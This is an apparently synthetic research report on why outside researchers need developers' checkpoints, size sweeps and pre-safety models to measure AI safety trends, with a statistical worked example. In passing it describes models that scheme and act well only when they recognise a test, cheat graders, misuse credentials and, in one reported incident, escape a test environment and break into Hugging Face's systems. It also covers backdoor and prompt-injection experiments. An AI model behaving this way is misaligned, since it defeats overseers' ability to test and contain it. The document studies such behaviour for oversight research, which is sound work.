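# The value of developers' internal checkpoints and size sweeps for outside research on AI safety trends

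## Checkpoints, size sweeps and models before safety training

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and outside researchers study whether the models deceive users, cheat on tasks or help with dangerous requests. Some of this research looks for trends, because a behaviour that becomes more common as models grow needs a different response from one that fades. To measure a trend, researchers need several models that differ in known ways. Developers produce many such models in their ordinary work but release very few of them.

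### How developers train a frontier model

A large language model is a network that predicts how a text continues, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Frontier companies describe these stages only briefly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers them in a few sentences, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the summary for the models that followed in November. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives a much fuller account in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six models of 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, along with their data and code.

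In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and gains most of its knowledge this way. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Because pretraining uses most of the computing power, the team made its main choices beforehand by testing small models, fitting a rule for the learning rate across several sizes. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably act as an assistant.

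Many developers now add a phase called midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. K2-Horizon's midtraining kept the next-token objective, so it fits most naturally as the last part of pretraining, but its data already included instructions and records of AI agents doing tasks. Base models in 2026 have therefore often seen a good deal of assistant-like behaviour before developers train them to be assistants.

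Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks in an environment such as a coding sandbox or a simulated conversation, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five expert models in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, merged their weights into one model and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations. Safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly, need not come last. Anthropic reports measurements from both alignment and coding environments within reinforcement learning, which suggests that it trains for safety and skill together.

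Pretraining produces small trial models, a base model and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Reinforcement learning adds more checkpoints, along with the environments, the reward signals and transcripts of the model's attempts. Training can also leave side branches. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, notes in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that a developer who sees cheating become a serious problem may fix the faulty grader and restart the run from a point before it began. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs for its six models, whereas a frontier company would normally publish the finished model and a document about it.

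### Size sweeps and the measurement of a trend

In a hypothetical study of false completion reports, where a model says it has finished a task when it has not, a researcher gives every model the same thousand tasks. The researcher plots the percentage of false reports against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training compute is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Because it varies enormously between models, the horizontal axis runs in tenfold steps. The result of interest is the slope, which is the change in the percentage for each tenfold increase in compute.

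The slope shows the effect of compute only if nothing else changes between models. In a size sweep, a developer meets that condition by training models at several sizes or compute budgets with one recipe (a combination of data, architecture and training methods). If the rate of false reports rises from 4% to 7% to 10% over two tenfold increases in compute, the slope under that recipe is three percentage points per tenfold increase, and the researcher can attribute it to scale.

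Real sweeps rarely vary size alone. Four of the K2-Horizon models, from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens and the same pretraining methods, and two pairs of them saw identical batches of data. Three of the four are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and they form a sweep of base models. The 36-billion-parameter model is sparse, using only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, so a comparison with it mixes the effects of size and architecture. The dense models also differ in post-training, which the K2 Team adapted to what each model could manage. The team gave the 7-billion-parameter model less fine-tuning data than the flagship and added a stage to stop it from falling into repetitive loops. Comparing only the finished models would mix the effect of size with the effect of those adjustments, and the same caution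 applies to the large and small versions that companies sell under one brand.

Parameter counts can also be misleading, and the order of the models on the chart depends on which measure of size the researcher picks. By the approximation above, the 32-billion-parameter model took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, while the 375-billion-parameter flagship took only about 2.1 × 10²⁴, because it uses 23 billion of its parameters per token and was trained on less text.

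### Why successive releases give a different answer

An outsider without a sweep can still test the models a company has released over the years. Suppose the company in the invented example trained each new product with ten times the compute of the last, and put more effort into training against false reports each time.

| Training compute (operations) | False reports, one recipe throughout | False reports, successive releases |
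|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²⁵ | 7% | 5% |
| 10²⁶ | 10% | 2% |

Across the releases, the rate falls by about one point per tenfold increase in size, although scale alone raises it by three. Better safety training lowered the rate by two points for the second product and eight for the third. An outsider sees only the right-hand column, which is equally consistent with other explanations, including one in which size has no effect and the recipe accounts for every change. Running ten thousand tasks instead of one thousand would measure the three percentages more precisely but would not separate the causes. Testing the public pool, meaning all the models from every developer that an outsider can use, adds data points, but each new company also has its own recipe.

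The confounding is large in practice. When Anthropic screened training episodes for misuse of credentials, it flagged Mythos 5.1 in none of the episodes from a fixed set of older environments, but in 0.43% of episodes across the model's full training mix, which included newer environments. The model and the classifier were the same in both counts. Anthropic therefore warns that some differences between releases may reflect the environments each model trained in. The company also found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded cheating or left openings for it, and removed them from future training runs. If a later Claude model guesses fewer passwords, the cause may be this change in environments rather than the model's size.

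Training data alone can also change results. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a midtraining phase of 500 billion tokens raised one model's scores on three coding benchmarks by 3.5 to 7 points, with no change in the model's size or later fine-tuning. These benchmarks measure skill, not honesty, but changes in data could shift a safety trend across releases in the same way.

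Outside researchers often cannot place a model on a plot of safety trends against training compute because they do not know how much compute was used. The research group Epoch AI's table of leading models lists no training compute for most of the recent closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 but marks the figure as speculative.

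A size trend is the change in a behaviour as models grow under one recipe. A generation trend is the change from one generation of products to the next, including the effects of everything else the developer changed. The generation trend describes the models people have actually used, so it is the better guide to whether this year's products are more honest than last year's. The size trend is more useful for judging what the developer's safety work has to keep up with. In the invented example, a fourth model with another tenfold increase in compute would make false reports 13% of the time if the original recipe stayed in place, and less than 2% of the time if the trend across releases continued. Which forecast comes closer depends on whether safety training keeps improving as fast as before, which can't be read from either column. A size trend measured under one recipe also may not hold under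 another.

### Checkpoints and the timing of a behaviour

Researchers can detect a behaviour by testing a released model, but they must test intermediate checkpoints to find out when it appeared, which narrows down the cause. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane proposed that laboratories offer outsiders access to several checkpoints so that they could follow how capabilities and behaviours develop. This would be a form of structured access, in which people study a model under the developer's controls without receiving the weights.

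Anthropic's measurements of grader awareness, a model's reasoning about how something will score its work, show why it is useful to test a model throughout training. Most of Mythos 5.1's longer coding episodes contained such reasoning. The rate was already that high when reinforcement learning began and stayed roughly flat to the end, so the reasoning must have come largely from something earlier. Someone who tested only the final model might well have attributed it to reinforcement learning, because graders are so common there.

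Checkpoints from the end of each training stage are coarser but still informative. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how post-training changes the way models use what they represent internally, by comparing six base models from four developers with their finished versions. For three of the six, the developers had released a checkpoint after each stage, which made it possible to follow the change step by step. One of these, OLMo 3, has three lines of post-training: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. All three start from the same base model, so differences between them come from post-training.

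Apollo Research makes a stronger claim for checkpoints in detecting scheming, which it defines as a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argues that tests of a finished model would miss a schemer that reliably avoided misbehaving where developers could see it and whose reasoning had become too obscure to interpret. An earlier checkpoint might reveal the tendency while the scheming was still clumsy or the reasoning still legible. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and concedes that checkpoint tests would also miss a tendency that stayed undetectable throughout training. If training was restarted, the checkpoints leading up to the released model may also leave out the period in which the problem occurred.

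Checkpoints from one training run differ in accumulated compute, but they are not a substitute for a size sweep, because the number of parameters stays fixed and other things besides compute can change. The K2 Team changed the data mix partway through pretraining its flagship and again in midtraining, so a difference between an early and a late checkpoint may come from the data.

### Models from before safety training

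Pre-safety models let researchers investigate what safety training has hidden. They include base models and helpful-only models. Developers train helpful-only models to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A reinforcement-learning checkpoint also counts if it was saved before any safety training.

A released model's refusal to plan an influence campaign is weak evidence about whether it could plan one. Anthropic therefore ran its test of such campaigns on a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1. The variant scored within the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of manipulation risk, but the company judged the result inconclusive because scores were already near the test's maximum and the targets were simulated rather than real people.

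The comparison is harder to interpret for behaviours like deception. If a helpful-only model makes false reports on 10% of tasks and the released version on 2%, safety training may have weakened the tendency to deceive, or it may have taught the model to behave well in situations that resemble a test. The gap shows that safety training had an effect and helps the researcher decide where to look, but further experiments are needed to distinguish between the two explanations.

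Researchers also need to choose the comparison model carefully. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so it often needs differently worded tests, and the change in wording can itself change the score. A helpful-only model avoids this problem but has had its own post-training. If a developer mixes safety training into reinforcement learning from the start, no saved checkpoint has all of the final model's skills and none of its safety training, so the developer would have to train such a model specially.

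### What an outsider can use in late 2026

Most researchers can use the strongest models only as finished products, through a text interface. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes typical access terms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has safeguards around cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, but neither version is the model as it was before safety training.

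The safeguards can also obscure which model a test measures. In one experiment, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 by hiding malicious instructions in coding tasks. The system diverted about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through the older model's responses. An outsider who charted the resulting failure rate as Fable 5.1's would have an incorrect data point.

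The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and examine from the inside. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) describes Kimi K3, released in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, as by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index, and its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure deserves more weight, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions.

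Developers who release open weights seldom publish the training history. A few projects do, including K2-Horizon and the 16-billion-parameter model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which comes with checkpoints from every major stage. But these models are well below frontier scale. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5, released in August 2025, took roughly fifteen times the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model. Outside researchers who want size sweeps, checkpoints or models from before safety training at the frontier have to ask the developers.

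## What researchers have asked developers to share

Proposals to share checkpoints go back at least to January 2022, when Shevlane published his essay on structured access. Outside researchers could then send text to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and read the replies, but developers kept many of the strongest models private. Shevlane asked for special researcher logins with deeper access than paying customers had, and for several checkpoints as well as the final model. He cited as precedent a DeepMind study that followed the game-playing program AlphaZero through its training. He argued that universities could no longer afford to build the largest models but could do the science of understanding them, and that no company could deal with every safety problem in such a model alone. Shevlane wanted access for research, whereas most people who have asked for it since have wanted to check whether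 a particular model is safe.

### Evidence from papers and interviews

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out what access researchers needed for safety work. They collected safety papers that five organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had published since 2020, and added papers that cited them. They then recorded which models each of the resulting 66 papers studied and how. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

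The models researchers studied varied with where they worked. Of 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied only models built by the researchers' own organisation. One of the 18 academic papers did so, and ten others used only open-source models. Seven interviewees, all working mainly in academia, said that access often decided which projects they took on.

Bucknall and Trager sorted access to models into five kinds. The first four are sampling from a model (sending it prompts and reading the output), fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them. The fifth, which they call "meta", covers the model's training data, information about its design, "training snapshots" (checkpoints) and "model families". They define a family as a set of related models that differ systematically in one or more respects. Examples include a size sweep, or a base model together with versions fine-tuned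 by different amounts.

Papers on alignment and on evaluation both used model families heavily. Bucknall and Trager describe two cases that show what goes wrong without them. A researcher writing as janus attributed an OpenAI model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned from several sources that the model had never been trained that way. Another group declined to compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version, because they could not tell whether the two shared a base model.

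Seven of the twelve interviewees also raised the difficulty of studying emergent abilities, which appear in large models but not in small ones. One was studying how models keep track of variables. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, which made the researcher wonder whether the open model's inner workings were worth studying. This is less of a problem now that the best open-weight models are months behind the frontier. But researchers still need a family of models of different sizes to find the size at which an ability appears, and the strongest open-weight models seldom come with one.

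Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", an interface for approved researchers. It would offer more information about each model, output probabilities, fine-tuning, continued access to older versions, and model families. Checkpoints appear in their list of kinds of access but not in their recommendations. This may be partly because they counted what researchers had used in published papers, a method that misses artefacts hardly anyone could obtain.

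Researchers have also noted that developers could share a model family without revealing exact parameter counts, because relative sizes are enough for some work on scaling. Similarly, a researcher who knows that one model used ten times the training compute of another can calculate how much a score changes per tenfold increase in compute without knowing how much either model used.

### Deeper access to a single model

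In 2024 the discussion turned towards audits. That January, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued, in a paper to which Apollo Research contributed, that auditors need to look inside a model. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises the reason, which is that an auditor should establish why a model behaves as it does as well as how it behaves. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. White-box access is complete, so the evaluator can read the activations (the values the network computes as it processes an input), calculate how training would change the weights, and fine-tune the model.

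Researchers were also pressing for helpful-only models and for permission to fine-tune closed models. Both help evaluators find abilities that a released model's refusals would hide. Some of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had already argued for fine-tuning on the grounds that certain capabilities appear only afterward.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divided decisions about access into three choices: which part of a model to share, what people may do with it, and who gets access. Two requests for "more access" can differ on all three. The three researchers found little evidence on which to base these decisions, so they wanted evaluators to measure how the risks change with the form of access.

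European rules then made the question more pressing. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expects developers who sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that is. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three access levels to fill the gap:

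- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2** combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a release that is significantly more capable than the last.
- **AL3** combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capability or a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

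The taxonomy behind the levels also covers how long evaluators have access, from none before release to more than 20 business days. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main aim is to reduce false negatives, which are dangerous capabilities that a test misses. Black-box testing can include helpful-only models, because "black-box" means only that the evaluator can't see the model's internals, whichever version is tested.

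These levels rank how thoroughly an evaluator can examine one model. An evaluator with AL3 access could record every activation but would still have only one data point on how behaviour changes with compute.

### Small "analog" models for everyone

In *Position* (October 2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues proposed legally requiring any company that releases a frontier model to release the weights of a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need an analog of 5 to 50 billion. The company would train the analog on the same data with the same or a similar architecture, then distil the frontier model into it by training it to imitate the larger model. Anyone could download the analog under a permissive licence. After a voluntary first year, regulators could enforce the rule through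 American export-control law and the EU's AI Act.

Their argument is partly political. Several attempts to regulate AI safety had failed over fears of slowing innovation, and they present the analog as a cheap way for outsiders to develop safety methods without seeing the flagship model. They put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget.

That price looks too low for the model Upadhyay and colleagues describe. By the usual approximation, a dense analog trained on all of a dense frontier model's data would need 0.5% to 5% of that model's training compute. The researchers acknowledge that cost would normally rise in proportion to size, but they expect savings from reusing data and infrastructure. Such reuse would not reduce the arithmetic in the training run. Their figures imply a budget of about $93 million, so the analog would cost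 roughly $0.5 million to $5 million, which a frontier company could still easily afford.

The proposal depends more heavily on the claim that safety methods developed on small models also work on large ones. The main evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. Oozeer and colleagues studied models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. They found a vector that suppressed the backdoor in a model of 0.5 billion parameters and translated it for models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion. In both larger models, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%, within two percentage points of the rate with a vector made for that model. Lee and colleagues moved seven steering vectors from Llama models of 1 billion or 3 billion parameters into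 one of 8 billion, where they worked about as well as a vector made for that model.

These results are good, but they cover small differences in model size. The largest jump is eightfold, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, while the proposed analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the model it stands for. Lee and colleagues did find that models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters arrange their tokens in similar ways, and that 70-fold difference is well inside the proposed range. But similarity in how models represent words does not guarantee that an intervention will change behaviour at the larger size. Upadhyay and colleagues expect a method found at 1 billion parameters to work at 70 billion or even 700 billion, which is an extrapolation from these experiments.

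The backdoor experiment also began with a behaviour that every model had. A steering vector for deception is hard to find in a small model that never deceives, and Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had complained about this kind of gap between small and large models. Upadhyay and colleagues point to studies in which capabilities improve smoothly with size, but a capability that improves smoothly can still be almost absent in a model a hundredth of the size.

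An analog would be of limited use for measuring trends even if every method transferred. Each release would add only one smaller model, and distillation would pass on some of the large model's behavior, including the effects of its safety training. A difference between the two models could then reflect size, imperfect imitation or both. Several sizes trained without distillation would be much more informative. A similar law could require these, though at greater cost.

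### Parity with a developer's own staff

*Model access for third-parties* (2026), a post from late June, called for "model access parity", meaning outside safety groups could use the same models as a developer's employees. Its author expected public models to lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and thought the lag would matter more as AI accelerated research. In one of the post's forecasts for February 2029, AI speeds up software research 84-fold for a developer's staff and ninefold for outsiders using a model three months older. The author was most worried that companies would stop releasing their best models at all, and less worried about late releases, safeguards, prices and limits on fine-tuning.

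The main argument for parity is that it would let outsiders get more work done. One reader commented that for studying the models themselves, fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the start of a model's reply matter more. Other commenters recalled that OpenAI had shared the GPT-4 base model quite freely around 2023, when few people wanted it, and that developers were more reluctant to share helpful-only models. Parity would let outsiders add the newest model to a trend across model generations a few months earlier, but it would not give them smaller models trained with the same recipe.

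### Access throughout training

Testing only the finished model had drawn criticism well before 2026. UK AISI had suggested testing at intervals across a model's life, for example when a model still in training beat the previous best score on general benchmarks. The most specific request for checkpoints came from Apollo Research in July 2026. It argued that a scheming model might be easier to catch partway through training, and so proposed three kinds of assessment.

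In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests intermediate models without seeing the training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, which Apollo thinks companies should try immediately, or let the assessor query the checkpoints directly and follow up on surprises. In a data inspection, the assessor examines the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement-learning environments and the model's attempts in them. Apollo wants these inspections because a checkpoint that games its training during a test may not have done so in training itself, where the behaviour would have earned reward. In a process review, the developer shares a log of the problems it noticed and what it changed in response.

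Apollo also suggested a modest pilot for data inspections. The developer and the assessor would pick two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and the assessor would examine only the data used between them. This would limit what the developer had to reveal and is a sensible way to look for the cause of the change in behaviour.

Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators needed white-box access because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognised a test. By September it was asking for more in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), citing an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo added that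 many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, and that models increasingly recognise tests. The incident is strong evidence for scrutiny before release but weaker evidence for checkpoint tests in particular, because containment also failed.

In October 2026, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* listed four claims that a developer should be able to support. One is that training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors. No one can establish that from the finished model alone. Apollo's proposed remedy was to embed evaluators at developers with the same access as employees.

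More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It asked every frontier company to embed several independent evaluation organisations, covering training as well as deployment, and to leave them full editorial control over their findings. The same month, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) described how this could work in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Embedded assessors would have the same access as a senior alignment researcher or staff doing similar risk assessments, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

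Charnock, Williams and colleagues want the assessors to test models for deception and reward hacking throughout their life, and to judge whether today's alignment techniques will keep working on more capable models. The second task concerns a trend, so an assessor who could test only one model would have little basis for a judgment. Company leaders had committed to employee-like access that September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and in November Apollo Research announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

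### Requests for audits and requests for trend research

The proposals ask for different things on behalf of different people, and few of them set out to measure trends.

| Proposal | Artefact | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane, 2022 | Several checkpoints, deeper research logins | Outside researchers | Trend research within a training run |
| Bucknall and Trager, 2023 | Model families, fine-tuning, model information, older versions | Trusted researchers | Trend research and tests of single models |
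| Casper and colleagues, January 2024 | White-box access | Auditors | Auditing a single model |
| Upadhyay and colleagues, October 2025 | One small distilled model per frontier model | Anyone | Developing safety methods |
| Charnock and colleagues, January 2026 | Graded access to a model and information about it | External evaluators | Auditing a single model |
| *Model access for third-parties*, June 2026 | The best internal models | Outside safety groups | Speeding up their own work |
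| Apollo Research, July 2026 | Checkpoints, training data, decision logs | Third-party assessors | Auditing a single training run |
| AI Evaluator Forum, September 2026 | Models, incidents and company practices | Several evaluation organisations | Auditing a company |
| Charnock and colleagues, September 2026 | Internal systems, staff, documents and models | Embedded assessors | Auditing a company, with one question about future models |
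| Apollo Research, September 2026 | Access equivalent to an employee's | Embedded assessors | Auditing during development |

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that its research has moved away from testing current models and towards studying how scaling shapes behaviour, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. But Apollo has justified its requests for access mainly by the need to audit. METR, which evaluates AI agents, has asked for more data on pretraining loss, a request closer to trend research.

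Audits and trend studies differ in what a developer would have to share and what the public would learn. Apollo suggested in July that a third party could review a company's sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, for instance that no checkpoint was gaming its training. That would be enough for an audit, but a trend study needs the measured rate of the behavior for each model and at least the ratios of the models' training compute. It also needs small and old models that the company will never release, which an auditor has little reason to examine. However, a trend study often needs less access to each model. Bucknall and Trager noted that much of the research on emergent abilities requires only a model family and the ability to send prompts and read the answers.

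## How much precision a developer's size sweep would add

Outside researchers can already fit a trend to the public pool, so a developer's size sweep is worth asking for only if it would show something the pool cannot. They can roughly estimate the gain with a short calculation before anyone grants access. The estimate depends on a few quantities that nobody has established precisely for deception or reward-seeking in frontier models. The values used here are illustrative, but existing studies help show which look reasonable.

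### A simple model of a trend

Take again the percentage of tasks on which a model falsely reports success. Suppose that within each model family this rate follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute:

rate = family offset + family slope × log₁₀(compute) + noise

The offset is the family's general score level, measured in the middle of the compute range. The slope is the number of points the score changes per tenfold increase in compute, or "decade". Noise is whatever moves one model's score off its family's line. Each of the three has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) that describes how much it varies.

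| Quantity | Symbol | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in one model's score | σ | 3 points |
| Scatter in offsets between recipes | ω | 10 points |
| Differences in slope between families | τ | 3 points per decade |

Researchers already use models of this form. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, gave each family its own offset but all families the same slope. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test of factual knowledge in 91 languages, let both the offset and the slope vary by family. Both groups fitted curves that cannot go above 100%. A straight line in percentage points is a fair approximation away from the extremes and simplifies the arithmetic.

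A noise level of 3 points is plausible. With a thousand tasks, the random choice of tasks gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Training adds more randomness, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed moved scores about twice as much as the choice of test questions did. Adding tasks would reduce the noise from task choice but not the noise from training.

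Families probably also differ in their offsets. In *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar deception rates even though Opus is the more capable tier. Claude Haiku 4.5, from an earlier generation, had a noticeably different rate from both. Two models with the same brand name therefore may not share an offset.

### Where the error in a slope comes from

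To fit a line to several models from one family, researchers normally use least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If xᵢ is the log compute of model i, yᵢ is its measured rate and x̄ is the average log compute, then

estimated slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Sxx measures how widely the models are spread along the compute axis. Now replace yᵢ with a + b·xᵢ + eᵢ, where a is the family's offset, b its true slope and eᵢ the noise. The offset is multiplied by Σ(xᵢ − x̄), which is always zero, so it disappears. The term in b reduces to b itself, which leaves

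estimated slope = b + Σ(xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ / Sxx

If the noise in each model is independent with variance σ², the sum on the right has variance σ²·Sxx. Dividing by Sxx² gives the variance of the estimated slope:

variance = σ² / Sxx, so standard error = σ / √Sxx

This is a textbook formula, given in Saylor Academy's *Inferential Statistics for b and r*. Psychologists who study how people change over time use it too, with repeated measurements of a person in place of several models from a family. *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance* (Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues, 2018) derives it as the limiting case in which the differences between people's starting levels are much larger than the measurement noise. That condition holds here, since ω is more than three times σ.

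By this formula, doubling the range of compute quadruples Sxx and halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models over the same range cuts it by less than 30%. Anyone choosing which models to ask for would therefore gain more precision from one very small model trained with the flagship's recipe than from several models close to the flagship's size.

### The public pool, a sweep and open families

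Suppose first that a researcher tests thirty public models spread evenly over two decades of compute and ignores which family each one belongs to. Each model has its own offset, which the researcher can't distinguish from noise, so the variance of the estimated slope is (σ² + ω²)/Sxx. The models' log compute has a variance of 1/3, so Sxx is 30 × 1/3 = 10. The slope's variance is then (9 + 100)/10 = 10.9, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points per decade. Allowing the models' slopes to differ as well raises the standard error only to 3.4. If the true slope were 4, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between −2.5 and 10.5.

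Even that is optimistic, because it assumes thirty unrelated recipes. Suppose instead that five developers each supply six models of about the same size. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* gives a formula for this situation, developed for heart cells taken from the same animal. If each group has m members whose scores have a correlation of ρ, then n observations are equivalent to only n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. In the paper's example, 200 cells from ten animals count as about 19 when ρ is 0.5. With the illustrative values, ρ is 100/109, or 0.92, so the thirty models count as about five and the standard error rises to 7.8. A researcher who treated the models as independent would still report 3.3. Romanou and colleagues similarly warn that ignoring families and other groupings makes intervals too narrow.

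Suppose one developer shares six models trained by one recipe and evenly spaced over three decades. Their distances from the average are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 decades on either side, so Sxx = 2 × (0.09 + 0.81 + 2.25) = 6.3. All six models have the same offset, so it doesn't affect the slope. The standard error is 3/√6.3, or 1.2 points per decade. To match that, the researcher using the public pool would need about 229 independent models, far more than the number of distinct recipes near the frontier. The result would still be an average slope across recipes, not this developer's slope.

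The public pool gives better estimates if researchers use open-weight families that come in several sizes, fit a separate offset for each family, and compare sizes only within families. With eight such families, each with four sizes spread over 1.5 decades, Sxx is only 1.25 per family, so each family's slope has a variance of 9/1.25 = 7.2, or a standard error of 2.7. The families' true slopes also differ, with variance τ² = 9. Averaging the eight estimates gives a variance of (9 + 7.2)/8 = 2.0 and a standard error of 1.4 for the average slope.

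That is close to the figure for the developer's sweep and needs no special access. But few families include several sizes. Cai and colleagues assembled 285 open models for their analysis, but these fell into 170 families, an average of fewer than two models each, and a family with only one model can't be used to measure how that family changes with size. They counted a base model and its fine-tuned versions as separate families because the effect of fine-tuning on behaviour is hard to predict.

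The next table shows each design's statistical power to detect a true slope of 4 points per decade at the 5% significance level.

| Design | Slope it estimates | Standard error | Power if σ is known | Power if σ must be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty public models, family ignored | Average over recipes | 3.3 | 23% | 22% |
| Six sizes from one developer | That developer's | 1.2 | 92% | 71% |
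| Eight open families, four sizes each | Average over families | 1.4 | 80% | 67% |

The last column is more realistic because a researcher has to estimate the noise from the same models that supply the slope. Fitting a line to six points means estimating two quantities, which leaves four "degrees of freedom", or independent pieces of information about the noise. With so few, the estimated noise could be much too small by chance, so the test requires a slope 2.78 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This lowers the power of the developer's sweep from 92% to about 71%. The open families supply eight slopes, which leave seven degrees of freedom for estimating the spread among them, and the power falls to about 67%.

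Training the three smallest models a second time with new random seeds would add three degrees of freedom and bring the statistical power back above 80%. Each of these models takes a tiny fraction of the compute of the largest, so a request for a sweep should probably include a few of these repeats.

### Whose slope the estimate describes

Judged by standard error alone, eight open families seem almost as good as a developer's own sweep. The difference is that they measure the average slope, whereas a researcher worried about a particular company wants that company's slope. The same problem arises in medicine when researchers combine several trials and then predict the effect in a new one. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* gives the variance of such a prediction, which is τ² plus the squared standard error of the average. For a closed developer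 whose models the researcher has not tested at several sizes, this comes to

√(9 + 2.0) = 3.3 points per decade

The developer's own sweep gives an error of 1.2. Adding more open families would not reduce the error to that level, because even a perfectly known average leaves an error of 3, the amount by which one family typically differs from another.

Suppose both methods return an estimate of 4. Eight open families would give a 95% interval for the closed developer's slope of about −4 to 12, so the researcher could not say whether the behaviour gets better or worse with size. The sweep would give an interval of about 0.7 to 7.3, which shows the direction but leaves the steepness uncertain. Both intervals allow for estimating the variation from few data points. If anything, the first is too narrow, because eight families give only a rough estimate of τ. *A re-evaluation of random-effects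 meta-analysis* makes the same point about medical trials, where τ usually comes from a small number of studies.

A researcher with both kinds of data can combine them, weighting each by its precision, which statisticians call borrowing strength. This reduces the error in the slope from 2.7 to about 2.1 for an open family with four sizes, but only from 1.2 to 1.1 for the developer with its own sweep. The public pool therefore adds little about a company that has already shared a good sweep.

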